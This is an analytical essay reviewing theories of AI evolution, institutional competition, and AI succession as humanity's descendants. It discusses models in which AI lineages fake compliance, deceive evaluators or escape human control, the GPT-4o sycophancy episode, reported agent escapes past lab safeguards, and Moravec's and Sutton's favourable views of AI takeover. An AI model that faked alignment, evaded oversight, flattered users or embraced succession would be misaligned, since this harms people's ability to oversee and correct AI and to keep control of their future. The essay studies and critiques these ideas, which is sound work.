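In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) finds conditions under which humans and AI can coexist stably. In the paper's simulations, too little governance could let one side dominate, while too much held back AI's development. But the model treats humans and AI as partners and includes no competing AI lineages. It therefore doesn't show whether a helpful lineage would lose to one that took the benefits without helping, which is the problem Hendrycks raised.

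### When penalties favour faking

People can also punish systems that seem self-directed by refusing to deploy them or cutting off their computing power. Lo and Zhao examine this separately, without shocks or rewards. An instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed loses a fraction $\pi$ of its offspring as a penalty, and evaluators misjudge a fraction $\epsilon$ of instances. A lineage can stay self-directed, comply at cost $c$, look aligned at cost $c_D$, or copy itself outside human control at cost $c_E$.

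Suppose that complying costs 10 per cent, faking 15 and escaping 20, and that evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Growth, as a fraction of what it would be with no costs or penalties, is then:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

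Genuine compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that range, it loses because evaluators wrongly punish a tenth of the compliant instances but never punish the fakers. If evaluators halved their error rate to 5 per cent, compliance would beat faking and escaping even at the maximum penalty.

All this assumes that faking compliance takes more resources than complying. If it takes fewer, no penalty can make selection favor compliance. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass a test, which suggests that faking can take few resources. Harsher penalties don't backfire this way in the model by Bashir and colleagues, but the developers in that model can't fake safety.

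Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a more pessimistic result about deception. In the model, AI systems design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get. Harris represents the possible designs as a branching tree, since an AI could produce a very different successor in a single generation. A program's long-run success depends on both its own score and how good its descendants are at producing further successful descendants.

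Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because nothing prevents a program from designing worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a copy that only ever copies itself, good designs never disappear, and average fitness approaches the highest value any reachable program can have. If humans allocate computing power in a way that rewards the sum of a program's real capability and its success at deceiving them, the population ends up with as much of both as possible.

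Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, which would remove one reason for deception to spread because there would be no human judge to fool. But evolving programs such as GenProg have cheated automatic tests too, and Harris accepts that such cheating would continue. Harris's result also assumes that deception has no disadvantages and never reduces an AI's score. In Lo and Zhao's model, deception does have a disadvantage, so selection can work against it. It would be useful to know how much harder it is for a real system to do a job well than to appear to do it well.

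In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates deception that requires no strategy. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value to the world, and selection acts only on the scores. Even when scores and true values have a correlation of 0.8, about a tenth of randomly drawn beliefs are harmful but score well. In another version, a tenth of the beliefs came from a group designed to be harmful and high-scoring. By the end, 32 per cent of the population's beliefs were harmful but scored well, because selection had removed many harmless beliefs that scored poorly. Deception fell significantly without loss of test performance only when Eicher combined improving evaluators, changing tests and mutation.

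To penalise AI systems, people must also be able to manage without them. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao apply their reasoning to this independence, which is a disadvantage in ordinary times and helps only when AI fails. If it lowers growth by 30 per cent and AI fails badly in 5 per cent of human generations, selection leaves only about a sixth of people independent. More reliable AI would leave even fewer, which could lead to what other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

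### How much the assumptions matter

The insurance argument works only if the instances in a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies with the same weights will often respond to the same situation in the same way. If they all always make the same choice, the lineage can't hedge, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the worked example with no self-repair, helping would then survive only if people were right more than 99.4 per cent of the time, instead of 85.5 per cent. Above 99.4 per cent, selection would favour helping all the time.

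Lo and Zhao's model also assumes that people restore each AI instance according to what that instance did. But a developer who repairs an AI model's shared weights restores every copy, including the unhelpful ones. Lo and Zhao recognise this in part of their analysis, where they treat a software patch as something every instance can use. The formula could still hold if people supported each lineage in proportion to how much it had helped, but not if they repaired or abandoned each AI model as a whole.

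Lo and Zhao also assume AI's effect on the size of the human population, rather than deriving it from wages, food or other causes of births and deaths. The model measures human success by population size, so a large and comfortable population with no control over its future would count as coexistence. The results therefore concern extinction much more than loss of control or economic displacement.

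Selection for helping can be very slow. At 90 per cent accuracy with no self-repair, the lineage with the best share of helping (7.8 per cent) grows only about 0.2 per cent faster per generation than one that never helps. If it started at a tenth of its rival's size, it would take about 1,140 AI generations on average to catch up. That is at least 285 years, longer than anyone expects the costs of helping and the accuracy of human judgement to stay the same. In simulations of the period after human control ends, Lo and Zhao found typical adjustment times of 600 to 2,200 AI generations.

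The behaviour that developers build in could therefore matter more for a long time than the behaviour that selection would eventually favour, though it could still erode. If helping reduces fitness by 5 per cent and people stop distinguishing helpful systems from others, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value over 50 AI generations. Later training can also undo what a system has learned from people. Brennan and colleagues find that this takes proportionally longer if the system has more experience of human rewards and retains all of it, but that limited memory makes the system more vulnerable.

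Finally, the AI systems in this model have no foresight. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao compare blind selection with AI that learns and passes on what it has learned, and with AI that also generates and tests variants of itself. When learning is effective enough, AI that tests variants of itself adapts fastest and blind selection is slowest. Faster adaptation would shorten the centuries of waiting, but it would also speed the loss of helpfulness wherever helping brought the AI no net benefit. A system that understood why people were repairing it could start building its own means of repair well before the next shock.

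## Replacement through ordinary competition among firms, states and users

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours AI that helps people, but only while people are useful to it. A similar argument applies to companies, governments and cultures, which serve people partly because they can't function without them. If AI could do the work instead, these institutions might stop serving people even if every AI system in them did exactly what its owner asked.

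### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence large institutions in two ways. They do so deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed, since an institution that runs on human work and thought has to keep humans alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. AI that can replace this work and thought threatens both kinds of influence, because much of the deliberate kind also depends on being needed, as with strikers, who have leverage only if their employer needs their work.

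In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Companies sell coffee to people because people have money, which most of them get by working. If companies used AI instead of workers, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and companies would gradually shift production towards whoever had it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved into more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be able to do that work too. Some of the damage could come early, because students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it.

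Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, trace much of public education and political rights to that need. Even autocracies had to educate their people, which in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

The argument about culture is explicitly evolutionary. Ideas compete to spread, and until now they have needed human hosts. This limited the harm a destructive ideology could do, because a community that it ruined lost out to others and the ideology declined with it. That limit would disappear if AI systems could sustain an ideology by themselves.

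Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Nobody chose to spread the persona, but users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm, and developers usually adjust their public models to suppress it.

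A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower and have higher costs than one that doesn't. Companies differ in how much they hand over to AI, those that hand over more tend to grow, and the others copy them or go out of business. Selection here acts mainly on institutions. Hendrycks relies on the same competitive pressure, but he expects it to produce selfish AI systems. Replacement through ordinary competition can happen even if the AI is perfectly obedient, so making every model do what its owner wants would not prevent it.

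Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the absolute kind, they struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. Extinction would take much more than competition among companies, since governments would have to let food and energy become unaffordable for most of their citizens and stay that way for years.

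### People who act on the AI's behalf

According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any goal would seek survival and resources. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, points out that today's language models have no lasting goal of their own and take on whatever goal each user brings. But the companies that own them protect their weights from theft, try to stop rivals from copying them through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), raise money, buy chips and electricity, and build improved versions. So humans already do most of what the thesis predicts AI would do to preserve itself and gain resources.

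Estep expects this arrangement to be temporary, because companies will delegate more and more of the work of protecting and improving AI to the AI itself, until control has passed to the AI without anyone having seized it. Estep compares this to training a self-driving car that has a full set of controls for a human driver. The human does all the driving at first, but by the end the pedals and steering wheel no longer do anything.

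The main evidence is Anthropic's report that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software by May 2026, while its engineers mostly directed and reviewed the work. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the models wrote a low single-digit percentage.

This shows how quickly a company can hand over work, but writing code is different from deciding what to build. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into machine code, have written most machine code for decades without taking control of anything. Estep argues that oversight will become hard to sustain once AI produces work that people can't carefully review. That is plausible, but the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how well people can review it. Better measures would be how often Anthropic's reviewers reject what Claude proposes and how many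 planted errors they catch.

Estep sees some merit in Hendrycks's appeal to natural selection but thinks AI lacks much of what selection normally requires: a regular source of truly novel variation, large populations of variants, reproduction, generations that live and die, and differential survival. This objection is strong if a single model is treated as the organism but weaker if selection acts across successive models, since developers test many candidate versions, keep a few, and retire old models when new ones sell better. Estep's own thesis requires only that companies want their products to succeed, not that AI systems evolve, and competition tends to remove companies that lack this motive.

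Estep also recommends that humans merge with AI to protect against extinction and irrelevance, and suggests that the leading AI systems might merge into one global system. The recommendation to merge goes beyond the prediction and is weakly argued. If AI supplied nearly all the ability in the merged system, the human part could become as irrelevant as humans would have been without merging.

Some people in the AI industry may welcome a handover. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz 2026) cites a report that some Anthropic employees agree humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI.

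### GPT-4o and selection by users

Users also help decide which AI traits spread. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

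The company then tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations looked good too, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

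This was domestication, because OpenAI set the criteria, controlled the copying and withdrew the result within days. But flattery also exploited the people doing the selecting. It raised their ratings of the model without making the model better for them, and OpenAI released the model because they approved of it. So the trait was selfish in Hendrycks's sense, although it spread for only a few days. The floppy ears of spaniels, Boudry and Friederich's example, also spread by pleasing people, but they don't mislead the dogs' owners.

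The model's later history is harder to interpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the loss as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Hendrycks had predicted that systems that are hard to switch off would tend to survive, and users' attachment did make GPT-4o hard to switch off, keeping it available for about six more months. However, the version that returned in August was not the April update, and some people simply preferred its writing style or had built their working habits around it. A trait also has to reach later models to spread, so keeping one model available is not evolution. The closest thing to inheritance also came in August, when OpenAI responded to complaints by making GPT-5 warmer.

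OpenAI made the final decisions throughout, and after April it began testing for flattery before each release. But the April version flattered users so much that OpenAI noticed within two days. If each update made a model slightly more flattering and brought in slightly more revenue, the problem would be much harder to notice.

### Whether competition defeats restraint

All these arguments assume that anyone who holds back will lose to someone who doesn't. Events in the second half of 2026 provide some evidence on whether this is true.

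In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

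Hendrycks had to rely mostly on scenarios in 2023, whereas this testimony comes from people who make the decisions. They have an interest in saying that nobody can leave the race, because it relieves them of blame for taking part. Willis and colleagues' simulated users could only copy whoever earned more, but people who see they are trapped can ask a government to change the rules, as these employees did.

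Some companies also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused parts of its model development in the summer after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, Lotz reports. Both pauses followed incidents, so they show that companies react to danger, but not that they will risk falling behind competitors before anything goes wrong.

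Anthropic's delay is a better test. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader replied that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have anyway.

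The delay probably changes little. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for the delay and for two versions of a waiting period, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. During the waiting period, a company may not use a new frontier model to help develop better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

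| Measure | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later, respectively |

A six-week delay therefore gains 2 or 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is small partly because research continues while pretraining is delayed.

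The estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how many customers or how much of its lead Anthropic might lose, so it doesn't show that competition allows only restraint that does a company no harm. A company could give up a great deal for a delay that did the world little good. The small number does show that nobody has yet tested the premise properly. A proper test would require a leading company to give up many months and observers to see whether its rivals overtook it.

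Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes a way for competition to favour caution. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is the same as in Boudry and Friederich's airline example, with job applicants in place of passengers. But the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits, who also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". And as the premise predicts, Amodei refuses to stop altogether, partly for fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

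Governments can overrule companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But governments also compete with each other. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

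American restraint might still slow China somewhat. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have weaker US models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. Copying between lineages, which can spread harmful traits, would here spread the effects of US caution. The benefit would shrink as Chinese companies caught up and had less to gain from copying.

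### Owners, workers, voters and laws

If AI replaced most workers, people would still own the companies and could live on dividends, government payments or a universal basic income. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but argue that people could be rich and still lose control. Suppose two groups of owners each start with half of a country's capital and reinvest everything they earn. One group insists on human managers and earns 5 per cent a year, while the other lets AI decide and earns 10 per cent. After 50 years, the group with human managers is more than eleven times as rich as before, but its share of the capital has fallen from 50 to 9 per cent.

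The other 91 per cent, though, would still belong to humans. The example shows power moving from cautious people to less cautious ones, which may be bad but is not the replacement of humans by AI. For AI to end up in control, the less cautious people would also have to lose the ability to take decisions back from it. Kulveit and colleagues think this would happen because AI would work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. Much of their case about the economy depends on this separate claim.

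Some economists would answer that people will always have work, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing takes time she could spend on law. Similarly, employers could gain by leaving some jobs to humans even if AI were better at everything.

The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it guarantees only that people can earn something, which may not be enough to live on. A lawyer who types faster than a secretary still hires one because the lawyer has only so many hours, whereas companies can build more AI. If an AI system does in six minutes what takes a person an hour, and costs 2 dollars an hour to run, no employer has a reason to pay the person more than 20 cents an hour for that work. Wages would fall less in jobs where customers want a human being, or if chips and electricity stayed scarce, though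 scarce electricity would also raise people's bills.

Rising wages would not show that workers are safe from replacement. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow while some tasks still need people and then collapse shortly before full automation.

People who lose their economic role don't automatically lose political power. Voters could demand higher taxes on AI, a share of its profits, or a ban on some uses. Retired people do little paid work, yet they keep their property and pensions, and politicians compete for their votes. Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich. These cases count against the view that states look after only those they need. But Norway still depends on its people to work and pay taxes, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves,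 so neither case shows what a state would do if it needed hardly any of its citizens.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. Society slides towards catastrophe in these scenarios without serious opposition, whereas people have historically fought over new technologies and changed their course. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. The employees' letter and the export controls of 2026 are examples of the resistance that Jedlička thinks these scenarios leave out.

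Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that each defence depends on an institution under the same pressure. Citizens might use the state to protect their jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing the state and public opinion. Resistance can also make matters worse, because conflict can accelerate a technology as well as restrain it. The success of the Manhattan Project, Jedlička's own example, led to much greater spending on military science.

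Opposition therefore makes the outcome less certain, and its effect depends largely on when it comes. Workers and taxpayers have the most bargaining power while companies and governments still need them. A law that gave every citizen a share of AI profits would be easier to win while a general strike could still stop the economy.

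## Moravec and Sutton: AI as humanity's descendants

Kulveit and colleagues warn of an economy that no longer needs people. The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast much the same economy decades earlier and looked forward to it, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. If he was right, a takeover by AI would continue the human line.

### Moravec's mind children

Moravec, who helped establish the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, made his case in *Mind Children* (1988). The passages in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* contain the main steps:

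1. People depend on two kinds of inherited information, genes and culture. Culture includes whatever nervous systems, libraries and computers store.
2. Culture evolves much faster than genes, especially since the invention of printing.
3. Culture still needs living people, but machines do more each year to maintain and extend it.
4. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can evolve without humans. At that point, Moravec wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

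These steps show that machines could carry on without people, but they do not establish the prediction that machines will displace people. Moravec's endorsement of that outcome needs a further premise, that culture is the part of us most worth continuing. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989) quotes him calling people "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture". Our genes usually survive us in our children and relatives, but much of what we have learned dies with us. On this view, a machine that preserved that learning would be at least as good an heir as a child who received our genes.

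In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview with the writer Charles Platt, Moravec described how robots might displace people. People buy robots to clean their houses, then buy better ones, and by about 2040 robots do every job at least as well as people. A tax on automated companies gives everyone a pension from birth. Then a company goes bankrupt and leaves its robot research colony in space unsupervised. The robots there compete for materials and sunlight, and this blind selection rapidly makes them more intelligent than those on Earth. Eventually they want the planet too. Moravec expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

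Moravec told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more make humanity extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct. He also argued that people in their present form will eventually face a catastrophe they can't survive, such as a large meteor. That is a good reason to want heirs who can live elsewhere, but it doesn't justify their taking over Earth as well.

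Leithauser doubted that even the culture would survive. He argued that people understand Hamlet or Gilgamesh across centuries because they share the writers' helplessness in the face of death, and that minds able to copy themselves indefinitely would not share it.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that machines would surpass humans and then succeed them as the main force behind progress. Clark (2023) noted in *Import AI 340* that Sutton did not claim the machines would kill anyone. Sutton expected that if people managed the transition carefully, humanity would have a "comfortable retirement", a phrase Moravec had also used.

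In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton set out the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

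All four steps are predictions, and so is the conclusion that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Clark's summary of the earlier talk mentions only machines. Including augmented humans matters because, if people who had enhanced their own minds with AI prevailed, humanity might have changed without being displaced. Sutton also told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, so even if the argument is sound, it would not show that succession is good.

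Patel accepted all four steps. The second is stronger than Sutton needs, because developers can build systems that surpass people without understanding how they work. The first doesn't show that nobody can stop those developers, because governments don't need a unified point of view to restrict one technology. In 1987 countries that disagreed about a great deal agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. An agreement on AI would be much harder to reach, because industry could find substitutes for those chemicals, whereas nothing else offers what superintelligence would. That difficulty makes succession more likely but not inevitable.

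### Whether intelligence brings power

The best evidence for Sutton's fourth step, that intelligence leads to power, is that humans dominate other animals. A similar thought underlies the "second species" argument, as Carlsmith (2024) calls it in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*. According to this argument, advanced AI would be like a second species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that is frightening. But the argument assumes that AI would be more powerful, so it can't also be evidence for Sutton's step.

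Among humans, the connection between intelligence and power is much looser. Sutton remarked to Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. The few who do control them gained that control through elections, parties and armies, and few people would call them the most intelligent humans. A reader replying to one of Joe Carlsmith's essays pointed out that smart people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, but don't because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AI systems might be just as divided. Another reader answered that if few of those systems were aligned, the result could look much the same to humans.

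The economist Robin Hanson argues in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that very intelligent AI might stay poor. He reasons that because the AI population could grow so easily, competition would keep AI wages near the bare cost of staying in operation. Most of the gains would go to whoever owned the land, energy, hardware and patents that AI needs.

Hanson thinks AIs' share of wealth could grow if they were more patient or productive than people. They might also collect agency rents, the benefits a manager can take because the owners can't see exactly what is going on. He says research on agency rents doesn't support the idea that these rents grow with the intelligence gap between manager and owner. But human managers and owners differ little in intelligence compared with the gap Sutton has in mind, so we can't learn much about the larger gap from research on them.

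In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) also proposed that voters keep even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", using tax law, corporate law and robots that enjoy serving. But he did not expect this to last forever. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that the future belongs to the "wild" intelligences beyond human constraints.

Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that at a Toronto event in 2023, the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Sutton that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The large animals that humans hunted to extinction look like counterexamples. Even if he is right, his claim hardly affects Sutton's fourth step, because AI could gain power over people without exterminating them.

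Intelligence is most useful for gaining power when whoever has it can also own property, give orders or act without being noticed. Companies and governments that delegate more and more decisions to AI are giving it some of these opportunities. Sutton's fourth step is therefore plausible as a long-run tendency. But for a long time, power could go to the people who own the most intelligent systems.

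### Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession

NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton called the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" at a lecture in Singapore that year. His abstract for a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, suggests that AI can be seen as a stage the universe was bound to reach. It suggests that people should therefore embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", which is the move from "is" to "ought" that Hume criticized.

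Sutton gave Patel better reasons. One is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so creating intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. It would be, but it could still have terrible consequences.

Sutton also argues from the history of the universe, which he divides into four stages: dust and stars, planets, life, and now designed entities. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Designers would understand artificial minds, so they could change them much more freely. But a later stage isn't necessarily a better one, as Huxley's example of the lichens shows. Sutton's description also doesn't fit today's AI very well, because developers only partly understand the inner workings of the models they train.

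Sutton also thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, which makes him open to change. Patel replied that Russians in the 1900s could have been right to want change, but they still needed to know what kind of change it would be before they supported the Bolsheviks.

Sutton wants any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which is hard to reconcile with his first step. If succession will happen because humanity can't agree on anything, it will happen to many people who never agreed to it. If those people could refuse, it would not be inevitable. Moravec had the same difficulty. He told Platt that everyone would be free to buy a robot or not. But anyone who declined would still have to live in a world run by robots, and when Platt asked about people who dislike such progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

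### What parents owe and may expect

Sutton told Patel that people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as something alien and be horrified. But calling AIs offspring doesn't change how they will behave or what anybody owes them.

Moravec thought the comparison with children implied a demanding duty to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Human parents have no such duty. They pass on their jobs and houses because they grow old, and those who can no longer contribute keep their homes and their right to live. Humanity as a whole doesn't grow old in this way, and it keeps having human children. If AIs are our children too, they are siblings of the human ones, and a good parent doesn't leave everything to one child. Human children normally take the place of the generation that dies, but in Moravec's forecast they lose their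 place too.

In return, Moravec hoped AI would look after humanity for a while, as some children can be convinced to care for elderly parents. He thought people could create "tame" superintelligences that would do this. A human child's sense of obligation usually grows out of years of being cared for. Developers would have to produce the equivalent in AI deliberately, and check that it persisted in later versions.

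Patel suggested a more modest kind of parenting, in which parents don't plan a child's career but try to raise someone who is honest and refuses to do harm. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, Patel doubted it but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. In Singapore, Sutton said that people should change the world AIs live in, rather than the AIs themselves, so that AIs see cooperation as natural. But if the AIs cooperate only because it benefits them, this approach faces Hendrycks's objection that reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer.

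Comparing AIs to children also implies that people have obligations to them. It would be monstrous to raise a child to enjoy servitude, yet Moravec's pensions depend on machines built to enjoy it. Sutton says it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Hanson agrees that enslaving AIs that might resent it is a bad idea, partly because they could revolt. He adds that AI wages would be so low that freeing them would cost their owners little. But people who freed their mind children would have less control over whether the pensions kept coming. All of this assumes that AI systems have interests of their own, and calling them children doesn't show that they do.

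### Whether descent needs shared values

Moravec thought the machines would deserve to be called humanity's children partly because they would "share our goals and values" (*Robot*, 1999). His own forecast makes this doubtful, because after many generations of unsupervised competition in space, the machines would have whatever values competition favoured. Sutton described a further problem to Patel. An AI might send out copies of itself to learn things, but absorbing what they brought back would be risky, because it could contain hidden goals that would "warp" the AI. If an AI can't rely on its own copies to keep its goals, people have little reason to expect human goals to survive a long series of successors.

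In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that by this definition most human genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as love, laughter and respect for law, which AIs will tend to pass on to the systems they build. He concludes that it would be a "huge evolutionary mistake" to fight AIs for being strange.

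On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that calling AIs our descendants mixes up separate lineages. AIs may inherit from human culture, but they inherit no human DNA. If AI wiped out the DNA lineage, people who resisted would not be making an evolutionary mistake, since one lineage would be competing with another. This is a good answer to Hanson's evolutionary claim. A gene that made people sacrifice their children for AI would not spread, because the AI would carry no copies of it. But the objection doesn't settle what people should value, and neither would proof that Hanson was right about natural selection.

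Many people value other things more than their genes. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten imagines a writer whose child is hostile and disappointing but whose books have changed the lives of readers all over the country for the better, and asks whether the writer would feel more parental affection for the child or the readers. Anyone who answers "the readers" agrees with Moravec that culture can matter more than DNA. But the readers earn that affection through what they took from the books, and the hostile child is still a descendant. AI could likewise descend from us without sharing our values, but we would then have much less reason to be glad that it inherited the world.

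The same distinction applies to a successor that kills people. Hanson imagines someone who wants to ban people from leaving Earth, because those in space would one day outnumber those who stayed and might kill them all. He considers this a mistake, since both groups would be our descendants and the group in space doesn't exist yet. But anyone's children could move to space, whereas no human child can grow up to be an AI unless mind uploading becomes possible. And if the settlers really were likely to kill everyone on Earth, precautions would be sensible whoever their ancestors were. Patel made a similar point about the Nazis. They were human, but people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would still worry about handing over power to it.

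Even if AIs are humanity's descendants, that is no reason to welcome their killing humans, just as parents would have no reason to welcome a child murdering them for their house. The comparison with children works best for a future in which people keep their property, live out their lives and have children of their own. Humans might lose control in that future, but they would not go extinct. A "comfortable retirement" for the whole species would still end in extinction if no new generation of humans followed.

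### Hanson on the drift of human values

Hanson has another argument, which doesn't require AIs to be descendants. In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he starts from three assumptions:

- Humans are culturally very plastic.
- Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
- Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

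At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. People could live alongside more powerful descendants whose values they found incomprehensible, even if nobody built advanced AI. Hanson concludes that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. He admits that a sudden takeover by a single AI would differ in some ways, such as happening faster and being less likely to preserve the property of "obsolete humans". A reader added that all humans die in the AI scenario, a difference Hanson had not highlighted.

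Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, used the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had just appeared. As Hanson paraphrases them, we can infer little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful, and most things it could want would lead it to kill us. He objects that the same reasoning would give us grounds to fear any descendants who had changed through selection or training, including human ones. He also doubts that people must get everything right at the start, since they might have a long time to observe AIs and reward good behaviour.

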